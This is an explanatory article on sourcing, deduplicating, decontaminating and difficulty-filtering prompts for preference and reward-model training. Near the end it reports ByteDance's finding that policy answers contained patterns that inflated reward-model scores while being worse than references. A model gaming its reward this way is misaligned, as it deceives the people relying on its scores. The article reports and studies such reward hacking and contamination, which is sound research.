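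NVIDIA also removed non-English prompts and those containing code, because the annotators were fluent in English but couldn't be expected to know other languages or programming. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then published comparisons for the same prompts in *HelpSteer2-Preference* so that they could test two kinds of reward model on identical data.

HelpSteer3 includes the code and multilingual prompts that HelpSteer2 had left out. NVIDIA hired specialist annotators and took these prompts from ShareGPT. It took general and science prompts from WildChat, partly to avoid repeating HelpSteer2's prompts (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). WildChat was also much larger than ShareGPT and was collected a year later.

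Usage restrictions affected all three datasets. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, so NVIDIA kept only the users' messages from these logs and had other models write new answers. This makes multi-turn conversations less realistic. If a user wrote "shorten the second one" but the new answer before it contains no list, annotators judge replies to a message that no longer makes sense. About 29% of HelpSteer2's prompts had more than one turn.

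NVIDIA's reward model scored higher after the switch to real prompts, but the data changed in other ways too, so the results don't show that the prompts caused the gain. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 66.1% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. HelpSteer2 also had stronger and more varied answers, and at least three annotators per answer instead of one.

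The prompts look even less important when the scores are split by category. Safety and reasoning each gained about 36 points. The reasoning score, which covers mathematics and code, rose from 54.9% to 90.7% even though NVIDIA had filtered out code prompts. On ordinary chat, the HelpSteer model scored slightly higher (93.3% against 91.3%). Wang and colleagues later stopped using RewardBench, partly because the good and bad answers to its mathematics questions had different formats, which a reward model could learn to recognize.

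### How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers have measured the realism of model-written messages mostly by having models play users. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each about a single task. For each one, they gave a simulated user the same task, let it talk to a chatbot, and compared the result with the real conversation.

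Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six user simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also praised the chatbot more and volunteered more about their lives and plans. Those built on GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made no more than a third as many language errors as real users, though GPT-5.2 came closer to the real rate. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly wanted a résumé written or edited, while GPT-4o mini often asked how to improve one.

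If a prompt supplies every detail, annotators can't compare an answer that guesses missing information with one that asks for it. A reward model trained on a pool full of such prompts would learn little about handling requests with missing details, which real users send all the time.

Detailed personas made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation when it played "a human user" and 2,102 when it played a persona invented for the task. It also revealed personal details in a less realistic pattern with the persona. UserLM, a small model trained on real users' messages, matched their behavior better on most measures, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

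*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers compared the shares of real and simulated users in each group, using a measure that is zero when the two distributions match.

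| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Simulators came fairly close to real users in what they requested and the background they gave, but not in how they wrote. A mix of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either one alone. Teams that use models to write prompts should therefore use several model families, since a larger model from the same family doesn't always help.

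Even a strong model given a full conversation has trouble writing the user's next message. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations, and another model rated how user-like each message was from 1 to 5. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94, and the largest difference was in how users spread information across messages. But the real message scored higher in only 63.2% of pairs, so this kind of rating can compare two pools of messages but can't reliably identify individual fakes.

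All three studies rely on logs from 2023 and 2024, so they may not describe today's users. They also gave the simulators a real person's task. When models have to invent the task, they can repeat themselves in subject as well as style.

### Three ways models write prompts

**Expanding seeds.** Self-Instruct, a 2022 method, starts with a small set of human-written tasks. A model sees a few at a time and writes new ones. Software discards those too similar to existing tasks and adds the rest to the set for the next round. Anthropic expanded 137,000 reinforcement learning prompts in much the same way. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) notes that synthetic data of this kind tends to become less varied as it grows, and that the results depend heavily on the choice of seeds.

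**Personas.** The team gives a model a description such as "a PR manager" and asks what that person might want from an assistant. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares two sets of prompts made this way with two sets that people wrote. One measure is how much each set shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text shrinks more. The human sets shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona sets by 2.84 and 3.20. The persona sets were also less varied on all four other measures.

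Longer persona descriptions may not increase variety. When Kambhatla and colleagues had models answer creative-writing prompts in character, the answers were no more varied with detailed personas than with short ones. But they studied answers rather than prompts, and their measures mostly capture wording, so two sets with similar scores could still cover different subjects.

**Sampling from a chat model.** Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. Xu and colleagues sent Llama 3 models only this marker. Language models continue the text they are given, so the models wrote something a user might say and then stopped. Repeating this produced millions of prompts without any seed prompts. The smaller model took about 1.5 hours on four graphics processors to write three million prompts, and about 50 hours to answer them.

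The method's prompts reflect the tendencies of the model it samples from. More than half of the prompts from the larger model were requests for information, which Xu and colleagues consider close to real use. But OpenAI classifies only about 20% of ChatGPT messages as seeking information, although the categories don't match exactly. Under 1% of the data was potentially harmful, so the method is a poor source of adversarial prompts. Xu and colleagues can steer the method toward mathematics or Chinese by adding an instruction before the marker.

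A model that Xu and colleagues trained on Magpie's data beat versions trained on ShareGPT and WildChat on three tests of chat ability. As with FLAN, the answers differed along with the prompts, because Llama 3 wrote Magpie's answers and OpenAI's models wrote the others. So the result shows that sampled prompts are good enough for training, but not that they are better than real ones.

Asking a model directly for prompts of a given kind can sharply narrow their range. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared mathematics problems from six models with human-written ones. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the models' problems were 41% to 112% more alike than the human ones. About 49% of the human problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Problems that asked students to analyze something and problems that asked them to connect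 ideas each made up less than 1% of the models' problems.

### Checking model-written prompts against human ones

A team can use a human pool both to seed model-written prompts and to see what they miss:

1. Set aside some human prompts that the model will never see.
2. Use the others as seeds, drawing each small batch from different writers and categories.
3. Sort the human and model-written prompts with the same taxonomy, and thin out categories that the model overproduces.
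4. Cluster the generated prompts together with the ones set aside, and look for groups that contain mostly human prompts.
5. Pay annotators to write more prompts for those groups.

The third step can discard most of the generated problems. If a model writes 10,000 mathematics problems with the mix above, 8,100 are computation problems and 1,900 aren't. To bring computation down to the human share of 49%, the team can keep only about 1,825 of the 8,100, which leaves 3,725 problems in total. Fewer than 100 of those will be analysis problems, so the team still has to commission more of them.

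For the fourth step, the team needs to know how much two human samples differ by chance. Mehri and colleagues' comparison between real users provides this baseline, and a team can measure its own by splitting its human pool in half and comparing the halves. This is worth the effort because Yu and colleagues' synthetic prompts worked better once their mix of topics matched real use.

### A mix for two teams

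Suppose two teams can each pay people to label 10,000 prompts. One team has a chat product whose users have allowed training on their conversations, and the other has no users yet. The following mixes are reasonable starting points, though none of the evidence above comes from testing exact ratios.

| Source | Team with a product | Team without one |
|---|---|---|
| User traffic | 6,500 | 0 |
| Annotators, ordinary tasks | 2,000 | 4,000 |
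| Published logs | 0 | 3,500 |
| Annotators, adversarial and borderline prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model-written prompts | 500 | 1,500 |

The team with a product relies on traffic for the same reason OpenAI did, and caps the number of prompts per user. Its annotators write the prompts that traffic lacks: tasks users have given up on, requests typical of business customers whose data the team can't use, and prompts for categories that have fewer than their minimum number. The model-written prompts replace real ones about illness and other private subjects, so annotators don't have to read the originals. For reinforcement learning, the team can add another 30,000 prompts from traffic, along with adversarial ones.

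The team without a product has to get realistic prompts from several sources. It can take prompts from WildChat, which is heavy on writing, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is heavy on software, and generate new answers to them. Its annotators write prompts from real documents, concentrating on summarization, extraction and recent uses such as agent tasks, which logs from 2023 and 2024 hardly contain. Several models then expand the annotators' prompts, and the team checks the results as described above. It can fill the reinforcement learning pool with more log prompts and cheap prompts sampled from a model.

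This team also needs a test set that resembles its future users' prompts. It could ask 50 people to use a prototype for their own work for two weeks, then set aside ten prompts from each. That would give it 500 realistic prompts before launch. These prompts should stay out of training.

After launch, traffic should replace the published logs first, since those logs come from other products' users and are already old. It can then take over most of the ordinary tasks from annotators. Work on adversarial prompts and abandoned tasks should continue, because ordinary users will supply few of either.

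## Removing duplicates and test questions

A prompt pool drawn from several sources contains exact copies, as well as near-duplicates that differ only in small edits or filled-in details. It may also contain questions from the tests the team uses to judge its models.

If a fifth of 10,000 prompts repeat others, the team pays for about 2,000 sets of comparisons that add very little to the reward model's training. Copies also give a prompt more weight in the loss. A random sample of 10,000 prompts with InstructGPT's mix of tasks would include about 190 extraction requests, so a template that appeared 400 times would count about twice as much as all of them. When copies of a prompt appear in both the training set and the test set, a good score partly reflects memorization. OpenAI reduced this problem for InstructGPT by keeping each organization's prompts in a single split.

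Prompts can also repeat each other in ways that comparing their text would not reveal. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes agent training in which every code repository sat in a folder with the same name. When the code was somewhere else, the model kept looking for that folder, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

### Repeated prompts in Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyzes 197,217 single-turn prompts that reached the researchers' models through Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% did if very similar prompts are counted.

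A company that has last month's Arena prompts therefore already has some of next month's test prompts. Companies that serve their own models to the Arena see every prompt sent to those models, while others could request only 20% of the data. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of all Arena data.

To estimate how much this access helps, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training data. They compared each resulting model with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

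| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputes that figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the gain might not carry over to the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* defends using Arena-Hard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and the Arena's. LMArena's list of factual objections doesn't mention the repeat rates.

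The experiment doesn't separate remembering repeated prompts from getting used to the kinds of things Arena visitors ask. Getting used to their requests would be a real improvement for a product with similar users, but the flat MMLU scores suggest it doesn't help much elsewhere.

### Finding copies, from cheapest to most expensive

The simplest check is to look for exact matches after normalizing the prompts, which removes trivial differences such as capital letters and extra spaces. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) applied it to about 148,000 public preference pairs. Of the 24,806 pairs set aside for final testing, 2,245 shared a prompt with another part of the data, though only 121 shared one with the training set. Exact matching takes one pass over the pool, but it treats "What's the capital of Peru?" and "What is the capital of Peru?" as different prompts.

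OpenAI used a slightly looser rule for InstructGPT and dropped any prompt that was entirely contained in another. This catches the repeat when a customer submits a prompt, adds a sentence and submits it again. It misses a change in the middle of a prompt, such as a new product name in a template. It can also remove prompts worth keeping. If the data contains both "Write a cover letter" and "Write a cover letter for a nurse returning to work", the rule drops the vague version, even though vague requests are common in real use.

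A more flexible method compares short word sequences. Software lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each prompt, then divides the number of sequences two prompts share by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. The result, called Jaccard similarity, is 0 for prompts that share no sequences and 1 for prompts with the same set of sequences.

Comparing every pair this way is slow, because a million prompts make about 500 billion pairs. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids most of the comparisons:

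1. A hash function turns each three-word run into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each prompt.
2. Every run in the two prompts combined is equally likely to get the smallest number. The prompts therefore have the same minimum only if that run is one they share, and the chance of this equals their Jaccard similarity, *s*.
3. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers.
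4. The software cuts the signature into 20 bands of 5 numbers, called rows, and flags two prompts if all 5 numbers match in at least one band.

The chance that one band matches is *s*⁵, so the chance that none of the 20 does is (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰, and the chance of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - (1 - s^5)^{20}.$$

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 rows | 25 bands of 4 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% |
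| 0.5 | 47% | 80% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Both settings use 100 numbers per prompt. With 25 bands, the software finds more of the moderately similar pairs but also flags more dissimilar ones. False flags are easy to correct because the software can calculate the exact similarity of the flagged pairs, but a missed pair stays in the pool.

The length of the sequences also matters. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a model that detects attacks on chatbots, describes a filter that compared runs of four characters and removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data, presumably because almost all text shares such short fragments. The team therefore switched to runs of three words. Filters that compare word sequences still miss paraphrases and translations.

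Embeddings can catch many reworded duplicates and test questions. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings, and software flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the right value varies by subject. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. They also found that an embedding model without multilingual training missed nearly all questions translated into Chinese.

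### Pairs to merge and pairs to keep

No threshold can make the final decision, because the pair that looks more alike may be the one to keep:

| Pair of prompts | Shared three-word runs | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a birthday poem for my sister Ana" and "Write a birthday poem for my brother Tom" | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Merge |
| "Can I give my dog cooked chicken bones" and "Can I give my dog cooked chicken breast" | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | Keep both |

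Annotators would judge the two poems by the same standards, so comparisons on one add little to comparisons on the other. The dog questions differ by one word, but the better answer to one could be dangerous as an answer to the other, because cooked bones can splinter and plain chicken breast is usually fine. MinHash with 20 bands would flag the dog pair 98% of the time and the poems only 47% of the time.

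Long pasted documents can also make different prompts look like duplicates. Two unrelated questions about the same lease may share 99% of their words, so the software should compare the instructions separately from the pasted text. For the remaining flagged pairs, the team can ask a language model whether a good answer to one prompt would be a good answer to the other if only names or details were changed.

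### Matching prompts against tests

Decontamination applies similar tools to a different comparison, between training prompts and the questions in evaluation sets. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, describes its procedure in detail:

1. Compare only the prompts, because teams often generate new answers for them.
2. Mark every token of a test question that falls inside a run of eight tokens shared with a training prompt.
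3. Count the two as overlapping if this marks more than half of the test question. If a training prompt repeats 25 consecutive tokens of a 40-token question, for example, it marks 62.5%.
4. Treat a whole dataset as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any test.

The team discarded every dataset contaminated with tests reserved for final evaluation. When a dataset overlapped with tests used during development, the team discarded it if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. This eliminated 11.3% of one mathematics dataset and 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, which overlapped with safety tests. One likely reason for the WildChat overlap is that test makers and WildChat users copied the same jailbreaks from the internet. Several rounds of decontamination lowered the model's scores slightly, perhaps because some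 of the earlier scores came from memory, and perhaps also because the model had less data to train on.

The team tried embeddings but found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from questions of the same kind. Eight-token matching also caught mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers, but it misses most paraphrases. Yang and colleagues had a model reword test questions, then checked whether matching runs of ten words would find them. The method had an F1 score of zero on every reworded or translated set.

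They then trained Llama 2 13B on reworded MMLU questions, and its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4. Training on reworded grade-school mathematics problems raised its score on the originals from 28.7% to 95.3%. These are extreme cases, since the models trained on rewordings of the whole test, repeated 16 times for MMLU. A few paraphrases among millions of examples would raise scores much less.

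Their remedy was to use embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question, then have GPT-4 decide whether each example was a rewording. This reached F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.99 on the reworded and translated MMLU questions. It also found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in a dataset that an OpenAI model had written, so test questions can get into model-written prompts without anyone copying them.

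### The overlap with RewardBench

The same thing seems to have happened with preference data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, built a set of about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources, and their reward model ranked first on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 prompts in their data might overlap with the test. These prompts came from a Magpie dataset that a large Llama 3.1 model had written. The maintainers suspect the model had seen the prompts in training and reproduced them.

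Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, on their data and two other popular collections:

| Preference data | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork-Reward, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork-Reward, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

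After retraining on the cleaned data, the larger model's average rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller model's from 92.5 to 93.1. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Liu and colleagues guess that the judgments in the removed pairs often disagreed with RewardBench's. This is plausible because a pair can share a test prompt but have different answers, and training on it teaches a reward model something about the subject but not which of the test's answers should win. The changes are about half a point, so they could also be partly noise.

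Checking for matching prompts can't detect every advantage a reward model has on a test. *RewardBench* (2024) warned about models trained on two chat tests, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 decided which answer was right for some of RewardBench's hardest chat prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments even if their training data shares no prompts with the test. Wang and colleagues also note that the best models score above 95% on RewardBench, and they use RM-Bench, a newer and harder test, instead.

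### What model developers do now

Some recent teams still rely on word sequences. *Tmax* (2026), which describes training for agents that work in a computer terminal, flags a task if it shares any run of 13 tokens with a test task, and found no overlap in its own data. To address the template problem, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed exact copies, but removed other prompts with shared wording only if they also shared something specific with the test prompt, such as a title, a named person or a long reference text. The rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

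NVIDIA used a fuller pipeline for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. It strips recurring templates, shortlists pairs using word sequences and embeddings, then has a strong model decide whether each pair is a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or only similar in style. NVIDIA tested the pipeline by altering questions from two tests and mixing them with unrelated ones. The model identified 87.5% of the altered questions from one test and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Matching word sequences alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and matching embeddings alone found about half.

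The pipeline removed 20,671 examples from NVIDIA's real training data, about 0.09% of the total. But those examples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 tests, including a quarter of one mathematics test. A team should report what share of each test its data matched, as well as how much data it removed.

A team should check for test questions again after cleaning its training data. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 21.3% of the prompts in one safety test still overlapped with the training data, even though the filter had used that test as a reference.

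If the overlapping training data is too valuable to lose, a team can remove the test questions instead. *RouteLLM* (2024), which used preference data to decide which model should answer a prompt, removed every test question with an embedding similarity of 0.95 or more to a training example. This makes the test smaller, and its results may no longer be comparable with those of other teams.

### Keeping a count in place of copies

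Repeated prompts also show what people want. If 400 people send the same question in a month, its answer matters more to users than the answer to a question that one person sent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had to use raw prompts to measure how often prompts repeat, because the Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes.

A team can keep one copy of each prompt and record the number of copies, how many different users sent them, and when. The number of users matters because one script can send thousands of copies. Weighting each prompt's loss by its number of copies gives the same average as keeping them all. Full counts are suitable for measuring overall satisfaction, while smaller weights are suitable for training for a wide range of tasks, as with caps on customers' prompts.

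Heavily weighted prompts need more than one judgment. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time, as they would if each picked the generally preferred answer 84% of the time. A single judgment would then be wrong 16% of the time, and a weight of 400 would count that mistake 400 times. The majority of five independent judgments would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

Some repeated prompts should stay as they are. Judgments from several people on the same prompt show where they disagree, and a repeated prompt with a newer model's answers is a new comparison. A user who sends the same request three times in ten minutes probably didn't get a good answer, so the team should record the retries before merging them.

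The team should merge duplicates before replacing personal details with invented ones, since the replacements could make two copies look different. When copies come from different sources, the team also needs a rule for which one to keep. *K2-Horizon* ranks its pretraining sources and keeps the copy from the highest-ranked one. For preference prompts, it makes sense to rank sources by how clearly the team has permission to use them.

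## Choosing harder prompts to label

After removing duplicates, a team usually still has more prompts than it can pay people to judge, and it often chooses among them by difficulty. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) includes "what is cake" among its sample prompts. A modern model will answer that well both times, so the annotator's choice will reflect tone, length or chance. With an advanced legal question, one answer may be much better than the other, but an annotator who doesn't know the law can't tell which. The most useful comparisons come from prompts that the model often gets wrong and that the annotator can check.

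### Difficulty for the model and for the annotator

A prompt's difficulty for a model is the chance that the model's answer isn't good enough. Its difficulty for an annotator is the chance that they pick the worse answer when one is clearly better. A prompt can be hard for one and easy for the other. Another of the sample prompts asks for ten sentences that end with the word "apple". Models in 2024 often failed at this, but anybody could check the result. A third asks for a step-by-step solution of a famous integral. Many textbooks contain the solution, so models learned it early, but an annotator who never studied calculus can't check the steps.

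Difficulty also depends on which model a team is training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the same public preference pairs, sorted from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%.

Meta made Llama 3's prompts more complex after each round of training and went further with Llama 4, released in April 2025. It had Llama models tag its demonstration data by difficulty and removed more than half as too easy. For the much larger Behemoth model, it removed about 95%. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using the latest version to filter out easy prompts. Meta credited harder prompts with a large jump in performance, but it didn't publish a comparison with an unfiltered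 pool, and none of this filtering was applied to prompts for human judgment.

### Scoring the prompt alone

The cheapest scores come from a model that reads only the prompt. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built a pipeline called BenchBuilder to pick test prompts this way. They used it to make Arena-Hard:

1. Take 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, then remove duplicates, multi-turn conversations and text in other languages than English.
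2. Cluster the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo give each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. Discard prompts with fewer than six points and topics that average fewer than five.
5. Draw two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

The scoring cost about $500, and would have cost about $45 with Llama 3 70B. To test the score, Li and colleagues compared a stronger model with a weaker one on 50 prompts at each score level. The stronger model's advantage grew with the score in all three pairs they tried. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time, though no person checked those votes.

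The criteria describe the prompt rather than how models respond to it. The integral meets six of the seven, and the "apple" prompt meets three. A team that kept only prompts meeting at least six would keep the integral, which models had already mastered, and drop the "apple" prompt, which they got wrong.

The share of prompts tagged "hard" also depends on the tagger. In 2024, Llama 3 70B rated about 20% of a million Arena prompts as hard, meaning six or more points. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* put the share at 37% for mid-2025, after a switch to DeepSeek-V3. Judged against the combined votes of four larger models, the old tagger found 49% of the hard prompts and the new one found 60%. After accounting for both taggers' false positives, the switch alone would raise the share from 20% to only about 24%, so most of the increase probably came from changes in the prompts.

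In November 2025, LMArena added a stricter category called Arena Expert. A model judges whether an expert in the field would have framed the prompt that way. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, 5.5% of all prompts qualify, and 3.8% count as both expert and hard. The expert prompts that don't count as hard are mostly advanced nontechnical questions, such as one about how ambiguous radio wording led to a rail incident. An example of a hard prompt that doesn't count as expert is a request for Python code to compute two dates.

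Expert prompts separate strong models better. LMArena drew equal numbers of votes from each category and measured the gap between the best and the thirtieth-best model. The gap was 56 points for all prompts, 66 for hard ones and 84 for expert ones.

### Scoring with the models' answers

A more direct method is to sample several answers from the current policy and count how many fail. Meta did something similar for Behemoth, using repeated attempts at each reinforcement learning prompt to order the prompts from easier to harder. For open-ended requests, which software can't check, another model has to grade the answers, and it will make mistakes. The estimated failure rate is also rough. With eight attempts and a true failure rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so the estimate is precise enough to sort prompts into three groups but not to rank them.

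Another option is to choose prompts by how much the answers from different models vary in quality. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected five answers to each prompt from different models, had Llama 3.1 70B score them from 0 to 9, and trained on prompts with low, medium or high variance in those scores. Low-variance prompts worked best, with results 2.2 points higher on average than those from prompts that two models had rated as top quality.

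Large disagreement often means that one model failed outright, so training on the comparison adds only an obvious lesson. Answers can also differ meaningfully when variance is low. Scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5 have a variance of 1.2, below the study's cutoff of 1.5, yet the best and worst answers are three points apart. He et al. found that training on pairs with score gaps of two or three points gave results 1.3 points better than gaps of one point, and 5.4 points better than gaps of four or more. A model made all of these judgments, though, and people may find close answers harder to judge.

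### Two studies with opposite advice

Some researchers have instead measured difficulty on pairs that already have labels. They usually use the reward gap, which is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. A smaller gap means a larger loss for the reward model.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) scored responses using an existing model trained with direct preference optimization. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, arguing that these produce the largest updates in training, then trained small reward models on four public datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

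| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth every time, but the full dataset beat both on three of the four. On the reasoning questions, the Skywork selection scored 61%, compared with 84% for the full set. When Qi and colleagues trained assistants directly on the pairs, the selected tenth beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons.

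Gao and colleagues also ranked pairs by loss, but they removed the hardest ones. They kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, which both teams used. This raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary training.

The difference may lie in the scoring model. Gao and colleagues scored pairs with copies of the model they were training, so a high loss meant that this model couldn't learn the distinction. Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already been through preference training. Their smallest gaps can also be negative, which means the model scored the rejected answer higher. Djuhera and colleagues found such disagreements in 20% to 30% of the pairs in four public datasets, including UltraFeedback. If Qi and colleagues' scoring model disagreed as often, it would have disagreed with the label on every pair in their hardest 10%.

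Some of those labels may be wrong, but that doesn't explain everything, because performance still dropped when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs.

Neither method saves any labeling, because both depend on which answer people preferred. Before labeling, a team can calculate the size of the gap but not its direction.

### Picking what the reward model is unsure about

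In active learning, the team chooses what to label before collecting the labels. It trains a reward model on an initial batch, uses the model to choose what people should judge next, and repeats.

The simplest rule is to choose pairs that the reward model rates as close to 50–50, but a rating near 50–50 can have two causes. Suppose five reward models, trained slightly differently, estimate the chance that answer A will win. If the estimates are 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, the answers are probably about equally good. If they are 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, the average is the same, but the models haven't learned how to judge the pair, so a label is much more useful.

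*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses this kind of disagreement to choose which worked solutions to label for a model that scores each step. *ActiveDPO* (2025) estimates uncertainty from a single model by calculating whether two answers differ in ways that earlier labels haven't covered. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a theoretical limit on the number of labels such methods need, which depends on how hard the particular problem is.

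Selecting by uncertainty alone did poorly in the broadest comparison. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models and compared rules for choosing two of the answers for a model to judge. They trained an assistant and a reward model on each rule's dataset. The gains below are over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

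| Rule for choosing two answers | Assistant, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the assistant and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing pairs by uncertainty hurt the assistant and made no clear difference to the reward model. Choosing pairs with large gaps helped both, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them trained a better assistant than 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000.

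All these rules used the same prompts and chose only the answers. A team can get a decisive judgment on an easy prompt by including an answer from a weak model, but the reward model may then learn to spot mistakes that the policy never makes. He and colleagues got their best results by pairing an answer from the model in training with one from another model.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that labeling pairs with small predicted gaps is a better use of a budget. It used simulated annotators and treated every pair as equally expensive, but real annotators take longer over close calls. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), one comparison took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

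*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests comparing answers to different prompts when both answers to the same prompt are too similar to rank. This trained better reward models and provided information about how scores compare across prompts, which ordinary comparisons lack. The annotators were again simulated, and a person might struggle to compare a story about a bear with an answer about taxes.

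### Six million prompts that didn't help

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tested whether more prompts improve reinforcement learning, where nobody labels the answers. They added five million prompts to an existing million, and the trained model didn't improve.

Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, either a known correct answer or the best of several answers from the starting model. A score above 0.5 meant it rated the answer better than the reference. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the team read them, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated their scores.

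The team then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, adjusting for differences between subjects, and trained again on these and the original million. It also moved coding and mathematics to the start of training. Together, the changes raised overall scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points on the team's tests, and by 3.2 points in human ratings of the larger model. Most of the gain came from the selection, which alone raised the larger model's score on the harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse.

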